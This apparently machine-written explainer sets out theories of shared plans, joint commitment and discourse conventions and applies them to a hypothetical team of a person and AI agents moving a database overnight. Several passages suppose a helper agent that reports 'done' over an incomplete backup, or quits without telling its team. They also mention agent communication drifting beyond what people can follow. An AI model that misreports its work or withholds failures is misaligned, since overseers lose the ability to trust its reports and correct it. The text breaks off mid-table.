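# Shared plans and communication conventions in teams of people and AI agents

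## What do "shared plan" and "discourse convention" mean?

A group has a shared plan when each member intends to do part of the task and is committed to the success of the whole, and when the members share beliefs about how they will do it and believe that the others share them too. A discourse convention is a regular way of communicating that the members of a group follow because they expect one another to follow it. Discourse is connected communication, spoken or written, that serves some purpose, such as a phone call about a repair or a thread of messages between programs. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists developed both ideas largely by studying how people act and talk together. The ideas now also apply to groups in which people work with software agents that run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

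### A database move in one night

Suppose a company has to move its customer database to a new server overnight. The team consists of a person who is responsible for the result, a lead agent that assigns the work and collects reports, and two helper agents. Helper A backs up the old database, and Helper B copies the records to the new server. Helper A then checks the copy against the old records. Once the person has approved, the lead agent switches the company's applications to the new server.

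Around one in the morning, a disk fills up and the backup stops before it finishes. Only Helper A knows that the file is incomplete. The copy and the test can still succeed, since neither uses the backup. The missing part matters only if the switch-over goes wrong and the team has to restore the old data.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, count a language-model system as an agent only if it runs in a loop of planning a step, acting with the tools it has and observing the outcome. Both helpers and the lead agent do this. An agent team is several agents working on one task, often with one agent that assigns work to the rest. When Reid and colleagues write that an agent "plans", they mean that its outputs would count as planning if a person had produced them, not that it understands or intends anything in the way a person does. The same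 caution applies to "believes" and "intends".

A group has a mutual belief when everyone in it believes something, believes that the others believe it, and so on. This team's belief that a backup comes before the switch-over is mutual, because all four members received the same plan and each knows that the others did. Helper A's belief that the backup is incomplete is private. If the lead agent notices the short file on its own, both agents will believe the backup is incomplete, but neither will know that the other does, and each could keep waiting for news that the other already has. The belief becomes mutual only when one of them tells the other.

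Common ground, a related notion from the study of conversation, is what the partners take each other to know and accept. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues argue in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (2004) that joint activity depends on the participants' ability to predict one another's attitudes and actions. People often overestimate how much ground they share. In Grosz's *Focusing in Dialog* (1978), an expert talks an apprentice through taking apart an air compressor. The apprentice can find only one of the two screws on the flywheel, and the expert explains where the other one is. It takes several exchanges before the apprentice realises she has been looking at the wrong wheel. Grosz found that speakers in such dialogues usually talk as though they were attending to the same thing, whether or not they are, and notice a mismatch only when it causes a fairly serious problem.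 The steps partners take to check that they have understood each other are called grounding.

### Lewis on convention

Most later work on convention starts from a book that the philosopher David Lewis published in 1969. Lewis began with coordination problems, situations where people gain from fitting their actions together and can do so in more than one way. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) restates the simplest case as a game in which two players each choose A or B. Each receives 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. Two drivers who meet on a road are in roughly this position. They can pass safely if both keep right or both keep left, but they risk a collision if one keeps right and the other keeps left.

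The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out Lewis's definition in full. Take a population whose members face the same kind of situation again and again. A regularity in their behaviour is a convention if, each time the situation comes up:

1. everyone conforms to the regularity;
2. everyone expects everyone else to conform;
3. everyone has approximately the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
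4. everyone prefers that everyone conform, as long as at least all but one do;
5. there is some other regularity, incompatible with this one, that everyone would prefer everyone to follow if at least all but one followed it.

All of this must also be common knowledge in the population, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis later loosened the definition to allow occasional exceptions.

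The convention lasts because drivers expect each other to follow it. A driver who expects the others to keep right has good reason to keep right too, and doing so confirms what they expected. Under the fourth clause, each driver also wants the last stray driver to keep right. The fifth clause captures the sense in which conventions are arbitrary. People can also follow a convention without ever having agreed to it. David Hume, whose account Lewis built on, gave the example of two men in a rowing boat who fall into the same stroke without having promised to.

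Communication conventions fit the same pattern, although they often require the parties to do different things. One of the encyclopedia's examples is a phone call that drops. If both people ring back, both get a busy signal, and if both wait, they don't talk. Each would rather the other paid for the second call, but would pay for it rather than not talk. A group can solve the problem by having the original caller always ring back, or by having the other person always do it.

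Suppose that in the database team, "done" plus a count of records means a step is finished, and "hold" means everyone stops. Other words would have worked, but the team depends on each member using these and expecting the others to. If the messaging software rejected any report without a count, the count would no longer be a convention in Lewis's sense, because the helpers would have no alternative.

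Philosophers have objected to nearly every clause of the definition, and some of the objections matter for software. Margaret Gilbert argued that conventions concern what people *should* do as well as what they do. If helper A posted "done" over a backup it knew to be short, the person would call that a fault, not just an exception to a pattern. Lewis had already argued that conventions tend to become norms, because people who see that others expect and want them to conform have a reason to do so, and those who don't conform attract reproach. Gilbert replied that saying conventions tend to become norms is a weaker claim than saying they are norms.

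Tyler Burge thought that Lewis credited people with too much insight into their own practices. Burge imagined an isolated society whose language is conventional even though its members believe it is the only possible one. A looser account, which doesn't require people to know of alternatives, is easier to apply to language-model agents, because one can observe that a helper regularly reports in a certain form without settling whether it knows that other forms would work.

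Other authors doubt that conventional practices can be sharply separated from other practices. Cailin O'Connor holds that almost everything is at least a little conventional, and that practices differ in how arbitrary they are. The choice of the word "hold" is almost entirely arbitrary, while sending a record count with "done" is much less so, because the count gives the reader something to check.

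### Same goal, fitting plans, shared plan

A convention can coordinate people who are not doing anything together. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, give the example of ordinary traffic, where signs and rules coordinate drivers who act at the same time, but nobody would call it teamwork. A convoy on the same road is teamwork, though the two are easy to confuse because the cars may make the same movements.

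The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* discusses John Searle's example of the difference between having the same goal and acting together. When it starts to rain, picnickers scattered across a park all run to a shelter in the middle. Another time, the same people make the same movements as members of a dance company performing there. The picnickers each have the goal of reaching the shelter, and they even avoid bumping into one another, but only the dancers are acting together. Agents that merely have the same goal are like the picnickers. If two agents were each told to "get the customer data onto the new server" and neither knew about the other, both might start copying, and one could overwrite the other's work.

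Separate plans can also fit together without being shared. In Michael Bratman's terms, two people's plans "mesh" if both can succeed together. If two people intend to paint the house together, but one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple, their plans do not mesh. Bratman also held that the partners must intend their plans to mesh, so meshing by luck is not enough. Suppose helper A has scheduled the backup for midnight and helper B has independently scheduled the copy for two o'clock. The times happen not to clash, but if the backup runs late, nothing in helper B's plan gives it a reason to wait or to check whether the backup has finished.

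People can have compatible intentions, and beliefs about what the others will do, without acting together. Searle imagined a graduating class at a business school who have all read Adam Smith. Each intends to pursue his own interests and thereby do his part in helping humanity, and each may believe that the rest will do the same. Their intentions fit together, but they are not cooperating. Searle concluded that acting together takes a special kind of "we-intention" that can't be built from ordinary intentions. Bratman thought ordinary intentions would be enough if they were connected in the right way. His approach is more useful for anyone designing or inspecting an agent team, because it breaks acting together into parts that they can look for separately.

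*Plans for Discourse* (Grosz and Sidner, 1988) argues for shared plans using the example of two children, one with blue blocks and one with green, who decide to build a tower of both colours. The children have one plan that includes actions for each of them, rather than separate plans for a blue tower and a green tower, each with gaps where the other's blocks go. On Grosz and Sidner's account, the plan consists of the children's intentions and their mutual beliefs about who will do what and how that will produce the tower. Later versions of the theory add each partner's commitment to the other's success.

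All three arrangements could leave the same database on the same server if nothing fails, but they differ when something goes wrong. Levesque and colleagues describe a driver who is leading a friend home in a two-car convoy and realises on the way that he does not know where the friend lives. If he had only his own intention to lead, he drops it, and nothing stops him from speeding off. If the two are jointly committed, he has to let the friend know. Helper A is in the leader's position at one in the morning. Under an instruction that said only "back up this database", it might log an error and end its run without violating its own plan. Under a shared plan, the short file matters to everyone, because the person's approval and the lead agent's switch-over both depend on the belief that the database can be restored.

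### From task dialogues to language-model agents

Much of this theory grew out of attempts to build computers that could follow a conversation about a task. Barbara Grosz, who first published as Deutsch, worked on such systems in the 1970s. Deutsch (1975), in *Establishing Context in Task-Oriented Dialogs*, observed that the structure of these conversations closely follows the structure of the task, and used this to help a program work out what a speaker's phrases referred to. Grosz (1977), in *The Representation and Use Of Focus In Dialogue Understanding*, extended the idea into a general account of attention in dialogue. In 1986, Grosz and Candace Sidner proposed that each segment of a conversation serves a purpose which the listener is meant to recognise. When they turned to plans two years later, they objected that earlier programs assumed one party wants something and the other works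 out what it is and does it. They called this the master-slave assumption and thought it a poor basis for a theory of conversation. Formal theories of teamwork followed in the 1990s. Levesque and colleagues defined joint commitment in a logic of belief, action and time, and Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, wrote about the subject for philosophers. Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, extended shared plans to cover incomplete plans, as when a cook has decided to make mushroom puffs but has not yet chosen a recipe. They intended their formulas as a specification for people designing agents, not as a program to run directly.

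Most of today's agents are built on language models. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) compares them with older agents, whose beliefs, goals and plans a programmer wrote out explicitly. A language-model agent's behaviour comes from its training, instructions, memory and tools. It talks to other agents in ordinary language, which makes it flexible but brings back the ambiguity that older systems often used formal languages to prevent. Many teams of these agents have a manager that divides up the task and workers that carry out the pieces, much like the arrangement Grosz and Sidner objected to. The paper also reports a criticism from within the older field that developers usually tune language models as single agents that respond to a user's requests, and do not train them to deal with other agents. Some researchers have combined language models with explicit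 beliefs and intentions, but nothing in the standard design guarantees that helper A will treat the short backup as the team's responsibility, so experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

### Why oversight comes into it

Human oversight is people's ability to see what agents are doing, judge it, and correct or stop it in time. The person in charge of the database move cannot watch every command that three agents issue in a night, and cannot read the plan directly out of a language model, which Bădică and colleagues describe as a black box. The person must rely largely on what the agents write to one another and to the person, such as the plan, the reports, and the request for approval. The messages that coordinate the team are therefore also much of the evidence for judging it. If a helper must report a failed step to the whole team, for example, the lead agent knows to wait and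 the person knows not to approve.

This works only if the messages are legible, meaning that a person who was not involved can understand them. "A: bk 97, cont." may be all that the lead agent needs, but a tired person reading it at three in the morning would learn very little. The risks that Reid and colleagues list for such systems include communication between agents that drifts beyond what people can follow and oversight that becomes overloaded faster than people can step in. A clear message can also be false. If helper A had written "backup done", the person would have needed other evidence, such as the size of the file, to find out that the backup was not done.

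## What makes a plan shared rather than merely matching?

Members of a team can hold plans that fit together perfectly and still not share a plan. SharedPlans, a theory that Grosz and Sidner began and Grosz and Kraus later rebuilt, is a detailed attempt to specify what is missing in such a case. In this theory, a plan is a state of mind. People have a plan when they hold certain beliefs and intentions, whether or not anyone has written down the steps.

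The theory grew out of Martha Pollack's account of one person's plan. In it, a cook has a plan to make dinner if she believes that doing certain smaller things would amount to making dinner, believes she can do each of them, intends to do each, and intends to make dinner by doing them. Grosz and Sidner extended this to pairs of people by adding joint actions and mutual belief. Their version did not require anyone to intend another person's action or require a special group intention. But Grosz and Kraus found gaps when they tried to apply it to real dialogues. Every joint action had to break down directly into actions by single people, so the theory could not describe a team within a team. It also did not adequately commit one partner to the other's success, or adequately describe partners who have agreed to do something but don't yet know how.

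### Recipes and two kinds of intention

A recipe for an action is a set of steps and constraints such that doing the steps under those constraints counts as doing the action. Grosz and Kraus write the recipe for an action α as R = {β, ρ}, where the βs are the steps and the ρs are the constraints. For the database move, the steps are the backup, the copy, the check, the approval and the switch-over. The constraints are that the check follows the copy, that the backup and the check are complete before the person approves, and that nobody switches anything before the approval. Most steps have recipes of their own. Helper A's backup might consist of locking the tables, writing the file and comparing its size with the original. The breakdown continues until it reaches actions that an agent can do directly, forming a tree. In a shared plan, no single member has to know the whole tree.

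An *intention-to* is the ordinary kind of intention, an agent's commitment to do something itself. The agent must work out how to do it and, at some point, do it. In the formal theory, the agent must also believe that it will succeed. Grosz and Kraus concede that this condition is too strong, since people often intend things they may not manage. They would have preferred a probability threshold but found no workable model of one.

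An *intention-that* is a commitment to something being the case, such as a partner being able to do her part. It does not by itself oblige the holder to act, but it rules out intentions that the holder believes would conflict with it, and it makes the holder consider helping. In Grosz and Kraus's example, Kate and Dan are making dinner together, and Kate intends that Dan be able to cook the main course. If she comes to doubt that he can, because he has to collect his child, she will consider collecting the child herself, if she can, or phoning a friend who could do it. A further rule covers help that only saves effort. An agent considers giving such help when doing so would sufficiently reduce its own effort for the whole joint action, which is why Dan, who is chopping onions anyway, might chop one for Kate. In each case the rule produces only a "potential intention", which the agent must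 still weigh against its other commitments.

### The full shared plan, clause by clause

A group has a full shared plan when it has settled everything down to the last basic action. The definition below is simplified from Grosz and Kraus's and uses the database team as an example. "MB" stands for "the group mutually believes that".

1. MB: every member intends that the group do α. The person, the lead agent and both helpers intend that the team move the database tonight, and each takes the others to intend it too.
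2. MB: R is a recipe for α. All four accept the same five steps and the same constraints.
3. For each step β that falls to one member, that member intends to do β, and MB: it intends to. Helper A intends to make the backup and later to check the copy, Helper B to copy the records, the person to review the results and decide, and the lead agent to switch the applications over.
4. That member has a complete plan of its own for β, and MB: it has such a plan and is able to carry it out. Helper A knows which tables to lock and which disk to write to.
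5. MB: every other member intends that this member be able to do β. Helper B, the lead agent and the person all intend that Helper A be able to make the backup.
6. If a step falls to a subgroup, the subgroup has a full shared plan for it, and the rest of the team believe this and intend that the subgroup be able to do it. This would apply if both helpers did the check together.
7. If the group hands a step to an outsider, some member or subgroup intends to do whatever gets the outsider to act and has a plan for doing it. MB: this will work, and every member intends that the outsider be able to do the step. This would apply if the team paid a storage company to make the backup.

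Under the fourth clause, Helper A knows a particular recipe for making the backup and plans to use it. The others need to believe only that there is *some* recipe by which Helper A can make the backup, and that Helper A has a plan using it, so they can share the plan without knowing how each part works. They need both beliefs because someone can hold one without the other. For example, Dan might think that Kate could make the appetizer but that she doubts it herself, or that she is confident but has a bad recipe.

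Without the fifth clause, Helper B could intend that the team move the database and still knowingly stop Helper A's backup. Suppose Helper B needs temporary space for its copy, and the emptiest disk is the one to which Helper A is writing the backup. Helper B's intention under the first clause doesn't stop it from taking the disk, because it may believe that the team could move the database some other way, for instance by relying on last week's backup. So it fills the disk, and the backup stops at one in the morning. Under the fifth clause, Helper B intends that Helper A be able to make this particular backup, and it can't knowingly adopt an intention that would prevent that. Grosz and Kraus give the example of a kitchen with only one lasagna pan. Kate's commitment to dinner would not keep her from using the pan for her appetizer, since Dan could always make spaghetti.

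This protection fails if Helper B does not know where the backup is going and so can't see the conflict, just as Kate will use up the mushrooms if she does not know that Dan's lasagna needs them. To be sure of catching every conflict, the partners would have to work out all the ways the others might do their parts, or tell one another everything all the time. Grosz and Kraus think neither is practical. They leave designers to decide how much detail to put in a recipe, and expect them to include more where a missed conflict would do more harm. In this example, it would have been enough for the recipe to name the disk.

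### Unfinished plans and outside help

Few teams have a full shared plan before they begin. A *partial* shared plan may lack some of the steps, a detailed plan for doing a step or getting outside help with it, or a person to take a step on. At ten in the evening, for example, the database team might have agreed that someone must check the copy without having decided who. The group still counts as having a shared plan if it has a partial one and a full shared plan for completing it. A partial plan doesn't require much. Grosz and Kraus describe someone who has bought a bicycle in a box. She may not know a single step of the assembly, but she has a partial plan if she believes the instructions are complete, intends to read them, and expects to be able to do or pay for whatever they call for.

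A full shared plan can also become partial again, as it does when the backup fails. Only Helper A knows this until it tells the others. No clause explicitly requires it to report the failure, but Grosz and Kraus derive a reason to do so from the first clause. Helper A still intends that the team move the database but no longer believes that the current plan will achieve this, so it must consider anything that would help, which normally includes telling the others. An agent that no longer cares about the move lacks this reason. It might still explain itself because it wants the others to work with it again, but Grosz and Kraus accept that some agents would leave without explaining, and that designers can build either kind.

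Contractors do not share these commitments. A team that pays a storage company to make the backup intends that the company be able to make it, but the company need not intend that the team move its database. By the same test, a helper in an agent team that receives one narrow instruction and has no commitment to its purpose is closer to a contractor than to a partner, whatever its developers call it.

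### Joint persistent goals and the duty to tell

Levesque, Cohen and Nunes wanted partners to be more strongly committed than this. They started with a single agent, which has a persistent goal p when it believes that p is not yet true, wants p to become true, and keeps wanting it until it believes that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q, its reason for wanting p, no longer holds.

Levesque and colleagues show that the individual definition can't be extended to a pair just by replacing "belief" with "mutual belief". Suppose one partner privately discovers that p is impossible. A rational agent can't keep a goal it believes to be impossible, so that partner drops p, and p is no longer a goal of both. But the definition requires both to keep the goal until they *mutually* believe that it is over, and they don't yet. So by this definition the two were never jointly committed. Letting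 everyone quit as soon as mutual belief lapses is no better, since any passing doubt about a partner would then dissolve the team.

They therefore introduced a weaker attitude that a partner can still have after discovering that the goal is finished. An agent has a *weak goal* p if one of the following holds:

- it does not believe that p is true, and it wants p to become true;
- it believes that p is true, and it wants this to become mutually believed;
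- it believes that p will never be true, and it wants *this* to become mutually believed.

With that in hand they could define a joint persistent goal for two agents x and y:

JPG(x, y, p, q) = MB(¬p) ∧ MG(p) ∧ UNTIL [MB(p) ∨ MB(□¬p) ∨ MB(¬q)] WMG(p)

MG(p) means that x and y mutually believe that both want p. WMG(p) means that they mutually believe that both have p at least as a weak goal, and □¬p means that p will never be true. In words, x and y mutually believe that p is not yet true and that both want it. They continue to mutually believe that each has p at least as a weak goal until they mutually believe that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q no longer holds.

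The duty to tell follows from the joint commitment. Suppose Helper A and the lead agent are jointly committed to the team moving the database tonight, with a complete backup. At one o'clock Helper A concludes that this is impossible because no disk has enough room.

1. Helper A can no longer want p, and the joint persistent goal is at an end.
2. The lead agent knows nothing of this, so there is no mutual belief that p is true or impossible, or that the reason for it has lapsed. The last part of the formula is therefore still in force, and Helper A must still have p as a weak goal.
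3. The first kind of weak goal is closed to Helper A because it no longer wants p, and the second because it does not believe that p is true.
4. What remains is the third kind. Helper A must want it to become mutually believed that p is impossible, and must go on wanting this until it is.

Partners usually reach mutual belief by communicating, so Helper A has to tell the lead agent. The same argument, ending in the second kind of weak goal, shows that a partner must also report success. The proof assumes that Helper A does not change its mind in the meantime.

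Irrelevance works differently from success and impossibility. Suppose the only reason to move the database tonight is that the lease on the old server ends tomorrow, and Helper A reads that the company has extended the lease. None of the three kinds of weak goal covers this case, so under the 1990 formula Helper A must carry on until both partners mutually believe that the reason is gone. Telling its partner lets Helper A stop doing work that no longer matters, but Levesque and colleagues do not prove that it must do so. MIT OpenCourseWare's reading notes on Cohen and Levesque's *Teamwork* list irrelevance, along with success and impossibility, as a reason for ending the activity that the team must be able to communicate.

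The formula also leaves out setbacks. If Helper A believes it can free some space and start again, p is still possible and Helper A still wants it, so the joint goal does not require it to report anything. Levesque and colleagues' stronger notion of *joint intention* narrows this gap, because the partners must mutually believe throughout that they are doing the action together. Levesque and colleagues expect signals such as "ready" and "uh-huh" to maintain that belief. SharedPlans handles the setback more directly, since a stopped backup has already made the plan less complete and given Helper A a reason to consider speaking. But Grosz and Kraus let an agent leave without telling its partners. Levesque and colleagues do not, though their rule ignores the time and effort a message takes.

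Levesque and colleagues argue that an agent can reasonably keep working until told otherwise, even if it suspects that its partner has already given up, because each agent can count on the other to tell it if the work has become pointless. If both quit at the first suspicion, the joint project would collapse, much as two players in a prisoner's dilemma do badly when each protects only itself.

### Bratman, Searle and Gilbert

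Bratman builds joint action out of ordinary intentions. What he calls shared cooperative activity has three features: the partners respond to one another's intentions and actions, are committed to the joint activity, and are committed to supporting one another in it. According to Grosz and Hunsberger's *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity*, he makes the connection between partners part of what each one intends, which is that they act together because of their intentions and through subplans that mesh. Bratman's account works best for the small details of cooperation. It explains why Helper B should free some disk space for a backup that is not its job, without assuming that anyone promised anything.

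Searle regards his we-intention as biologically basic and places it in individual heads rather than in a group mind. His account explains how one action can have two descriptions at once. For example, a football player blocks the defensive end as part of *our* running a pass play. The account also distinguishes the business school graduates from a second class that has made a pact to help humanity by the same selfish means. The two classes could behave identically, but only the second is cooperating.

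Margaret Gilbert starts from what partners owe each other. She holds that people who share an intention are jointly committed to "intend as a body". Each has obligations to the others and the right to hold them to theirs, and no one can cancel the commitment alone. If the lead agent decided to skip the check of the copy, Bratman could say that its plan no longer meshes with the others'. Gilbert could add that the lead agent had no right to make that decision alone, and that the person is entitled to complain. She also holds that a group can share an intention even if no member personally intends to act on it, which neither Bratman nor Searle would accept. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* sets out her related claim that a group does not believe something merely because most members believe it and all of them know that most do.

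### Who may change the plan?

Grosz and Hunsberger think these disputes have focused on the wrong thing. In their view, acting together differs from acting alone mainly in how intentions *change*. Every plan starts with gaps, and someone acting alone fills them as she likes. Suppose two friends each intend "that we make dinner tonight". If one privately settles on Martha's house and the other on Larry's, they no longer intend the same thing, although each has only filled in a detail.

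Grosz and Hunsberger therefore add to SharedPlans the rule that members may update their intentions about what the group does only in accordance with the group's decisions. A subgroup may not make these updates for the rest. When a group decides to act together, every member must intend that the group do so. When it decides on a time, place or method, every member must add that choice to the intention. When it gives a task to one member, that member must intend to do it, and the others must intend that the member be able to. The member may then decide how to do the task, within the constraints of the plan. For example, helper A may choose how to compress the backup without asking anyone, but it may not move the switch-over from three o'clock to four.

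People may be able to settle something with a nod and a wink, but software agents need an exact procedure. According to Grosz and Hunsberger, its designer has to specify what input each member can give and when, which combinations of inputs make a decision, and how everyone learns the result. Members may learn the result at different times, as long as each can eventually verify it.

Grosz and Hunsberger argue that this one rule meets most of the philosophers' requirements. It relies on individual intentions, as Bratman wanted, but their content is simpler than he thought necessary. It distinguishes Searle's two groups of graduates, because only those who made the pact intend "that we help humanity by each pursuing our own interests". It also meets Gilbert's requirements that members have obligations and that nobody can change the plan alone. Grosz and Hunsberger decline to model her claim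 that a group may intend what no member does, because they think its merit is debatable.

The reconciliation works better as a design than as a philosophical account. Searle could reply that the word "we" in "that we help humanity" already contains the cooperation it is supposed to explain. Gilbert could say that the rule stipulates obligations without showing why breaking one wrongs a partner. But the person running the database move can still apply the rule, because a log can show whether an agent changed a shared detail without a decision by the team.

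### Can a team ever have a mutual belief?

Nearly every clause in these theories relies on mutual belief, which has infinitely many levels of beliefs about beliefs. A missing belief at a higher level can change what someone does. In Levesque and colleagues' convoy, the driver behind has engine trouble and would like to pull over, and the leader is willing to stop and wait. If the follower does not know that the leader is willing, he may keep going for fear that the leader will take his stopping as a sign that he now knows the way. This can happen even though both drivers are considerate and neither has misread anything.

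Partners can't be certain of reaching mutual belief over an unreliable channel. Computer scientists call this the coordinated attack problem, after a story about two generals who must attack at the same hour but can communicate only by messengers whom the enemy may capture. In the database move, suppose the person must close the company's web shop at the moment the lead agent switches the database, because orders will be lost if only one of them acts. The person writes "three o'clock". The message may not arrive, so the person needs the agent to confirm it. The confirmation may not arrive either, so the agent needs to know that it did, and so on.

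If messages can get lost, sending more of them can't guarantee that two teammates act together. Suppose some exchange did guarantee it, and take the shortest one that does. The sender of the last message can't tell whether it arrives, and so must act either way. The other must then also act either way, or the guarantee would fail. The exchange would therefore work without the last message, which contradicts the assumption that it was the shortest.

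Levesque and colleagues mention the problem and set it aside by assuming that partners can always reach the mutual belief they need. Nguyen and Wobcke, who turned the SharedPlans theory into working software, point out in *A Flexible Framework for SharedPlans* that the theory does not specify how agents reach it. Nguyen and Wobcke assume that agents tell the truth and that every message arrives within a known time, which is enough to establish mutual belief. If everyone knows that messages take at most a minute, then a minute after a time-stamped announcement they all know that everyone has received it, and know that the others know. However, this depends on the assumption about delivery time, which a real network may violate.

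A more modest reply is that partners assume mutual belief until they have reason not to. The lead agent assumes the person has read its message. If no reply comes or the person does something odd, it drops the assumption and asks. This describes ordinary cooperation better than infinite certainty does. Nguyen and Wobcke's agents do something similar in practice. A leader asks every member to commit to a recipe and adopts it only if all agree. Nguyen and Wobcke then credit the team with mutual belief, though no agent stores that belief as such. A team that works this way can be wrong about what it shares and not notice for a while, like Grosz's apprentice with the wrong wheel. Levesque and colleagues' definition has the opposite problem, because one partner's mere belief that the other thinks him suspicious is enough to undo a joint commitment.

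David Lewis offered another way to stop the regress, by looking at the evidence rather than the beliefs. If two people sit at a table with a lit candle between them, each can see the candle and see that the other is placed to see it. This gives each of them a reason for every further level of belief, without having to work through the levels one at a time. A status board could do the same for the database team if all four members read it before each step and know that the others do. It would no longer do so if a helper stalled and stopped reading. The team would thus be replacing an unreliable channel with a habit that might also fail, but someone can check whether an agent has read a page.

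The proof rules out a guarantee, but it still allows the parties to be almost sure. Few steps in the database move need even that, because few require two parties to act at the same instant. If the person's approval gets lost, the lead agent waits, which only delays the move.

### Coordinating without mutual belief

Some authors try to explain joint action without these mental states instead of revising the accounts of them. In *Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly*, Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2022) note that after four decades of work, philosophers broadly agree that special states of the people acting explain joint action. They propose starting instead from a collective goal and leaving open what mechanism directs people's actions toward it. This approach is appealing when the actors are language models, whose mental states are in dispute.

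In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay*, Rodriguez (2026) argues that teams of language-model agents can coordinate better without any mutual belief. Rodriguez models the approach on termites, which build a nest by responding to what others have built, without any of them knowing a plan. The agents work on one shared document, a schedule of meetings. A program gives each part of the schedule a score, called "pressure", for faults such as double bookings. Each agent looks at a bad part and proposes a change, which the program keeps only if it lowers the score. The program also gradually reduces the credit for old repairs, so that agents go back to parts that seemed finished. The agents don't send each other messages. In Rodriguez's view, the shared document replaces mutual belief because every agent sees the same faults in it.

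Rodriguez compared five methods, with 270 trials of each. Agents with a shared schedule solved 48.5 per cent of the problems, compared with 11.1 per cent for agents that discussed the schedule with one another and 1.5 per cent for a team with a manager. Only the shared-schedule method solved any medium or hard problems. It used about four times as much text per trial as the discussion method, but slightly less per solved problem.

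These results show that agents can coordinate without modelling one another's beliefs, but they are weaker evidence that such modelling is a burden. The manager always sent its workers to the worst part of the schedule, which was usually the worst because it was hard to fix. In two thirds of its trials, the manager made no successful change. A manager that moved on after a few failures might have done much better. The comparison used very small models and only one kind of task, and no team used SharedPlans or joint persistent goals. As Rodriguez acknowledges, scheduling also suits the method because repairing one part seldom damages a distant one.

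Parts of the database move work this way. If Helper B's copy contained thousands of mismatched records, several agents could repair them from a common list without knowing one another's intentions. But the switch-over is a single step that is hard to reverse and depends on a backup made hours earlier. Unless a designer had thought to count an incomplete backup as a fault, nothing on the common list would stop the agents from switching over before the backup was complete. Some of the shared plan is now in the scoring rule instead of in the agents, so whoever wrote that rule had to foresee what would matter.

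Rodriguez concedes that the method makes the team harder to question. Partners with shared plans or joint intentions can discuss why they are acting and what they are committed to, whereas agents that follow scores can explain neither. Several agents may have worked on the same part, leaving nobody accountable for the result. Finding out who made a bad change takes detailed logs, which the method does not provide. Those logs could show which change lowered which score, but not why an agent chose that change over another. Rodriguez accepts this for work whose results are easy to check. Where someone must justify decisions to other people, Rodriguez still recommends a hierarchy that assigns tasks explicitly, despite the extra overhead.

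## How does a conversation follow the structure of the task?

People carrying out a shared plan usually talk to fill gaps in the plan, get past obstacles and tell one another that a step is finished. Their conversation therefore tends to follow the divisions of the task, as Deutsch noticed in the 1970s. A listener who knows the task can use this structure to work out why a remark comes when it does and what its words refer to.

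### Which screw?

In one of the air-compressor dialogues, the apprentice has loosened the two setscrews that hold the flywheel but can't get the wheel off. The expert tells her to use a tool called a wheelpuller, and then to loosen "the screw in the center". The expert means a screw that is part of the wheelpuller, although the only screws anyone has mentioned so far are the setscrews.

Grosz explains this by what the two speakers are attending to. When the apprentice says that the setscrews are loose, "but I'm having trouble getting the wheel off", she moves on to a new problem, and the speakers stop attending to the setscrews. They then attend to the wheelpuller and its parts. Grosz observed that some readers who don't know the tool find the instruction baffling because they think the talk of screws is over.

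To give a program the same ability, Grosz divided its knowledge into "focus spaces", each holding the items that matter to one part of a dialogue. A model of the task guided the program in moving between them. Grosz also used the task model as an index, so that the program could find relevant concepts more efficiently (*The Representation and Use of Focus in a System for Understanding Dialogs*, 1977). *Determining Verb Phrase Referents in Dialogs* (Robinson, 1981) describes a working program, TDUS, that played the expert in a dialogue about assembling the compressor and drew conclusions about the state of the work from what the apprentice said.

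### Segments, purposes and focus

*Attention, Intentions, and the Structure of Discourse* (Grosz and Sidner, 1986) separated the breakdown of the task from the record of the speakers' attention, which some readers of the earlier work had taken to be the same structure. It also extended the account from task dialogues to discourse in general. In this theory, every discourse has a linguistic structure, an intentional structure and an attentional state.

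The *linguistic structure* of a conversation is the division of its utterances into segments. A segment may contain smaller segments, and it can break off and resume later. Evidence that people hear these divisions was still thin in 1986. One researcher had asked several people to divide a set of dialogues and reported that they mostly agreed, except about utterances at the boundaries. Others had found that pauses differ in length at boundaries and that people speak more slowly at the start of a segment. Agents that exchange text have no pauses or changes in speaking rate to go by, so they must rely on the wording.

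The *intentional structure* consists of the purposes behind the segments. A discourse segment purpose is the speaker's aim in beginning a segment, and the speaker must want the listener to recognise it. A compliment, for example, works only if the hearer recognises it as one. Wanting to impress somebody doesn't count as a segment purpose, because it can work without being recognised, just as a shout of "boo" can startle someone who has no idea why the other person shouted.

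Grosz and Sidner relied on two relations between purposes instead of trying to list every purpose a conversation can have, because the list would be endless. One purpose *dominates* another if satisfying the second is meant to help satisfy the first. One purpose *satisfaction-precedes* another if it must be satisfied before the other.

These purposes only partly match the plan for the task. A general plan for removing a flywheel includes loosening the screws, but it has no step for an apprentice who can find only one of them. Her question about the missing screws still opens a segment, and the purpose of removing the flywheel dominates that segment's purpose. The apprentice also does many things, such as picking up the wrench, that neither speaker mentions.

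The *attentional state* records what is salient at a given moment. Grosz and Sidner model it as a stack of focus spaces, in which spaces can be added or removed only at the top. Each space contains one segment's purpose and the things that are salient in that segment. When a new purpose serves the current one, its space goes on top (a "push"). When speakers satisfy a purpose, its space comes off (a "pop"). If a new purpose serves one further down the stack, the spaces above that one come off first. By the end of a normal conversation, the stack is empty but the intentional structure is complete.

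### A conversation about the backup

Suppose it is just after 2 a.m. Helper B has copied the customer records and Helper A has checked the copy, but Helper A has not reported that its backup stopped at 1 a.m. A conversation about the whole move is already open, so its space is at the bottom of the stack. The lead agent now turns to the backup.

| Line | Speaker | Message | Effect | Stack afterwards (top at right) |
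|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lead agent | First, we need a complete backup. Helper A, is it ready? | opens *backup* | move, backup |
| 2 | Helper A | No, it stopped at one o'clock. | continues *backup* | move, backup |
| 3 | Helper A | The disk is full. Which other disk can I use? | opens *disk* | move, backup, disk |
| 4 | Lead agent | Try the archive disk. | continues *disk* | move, backup, disk |
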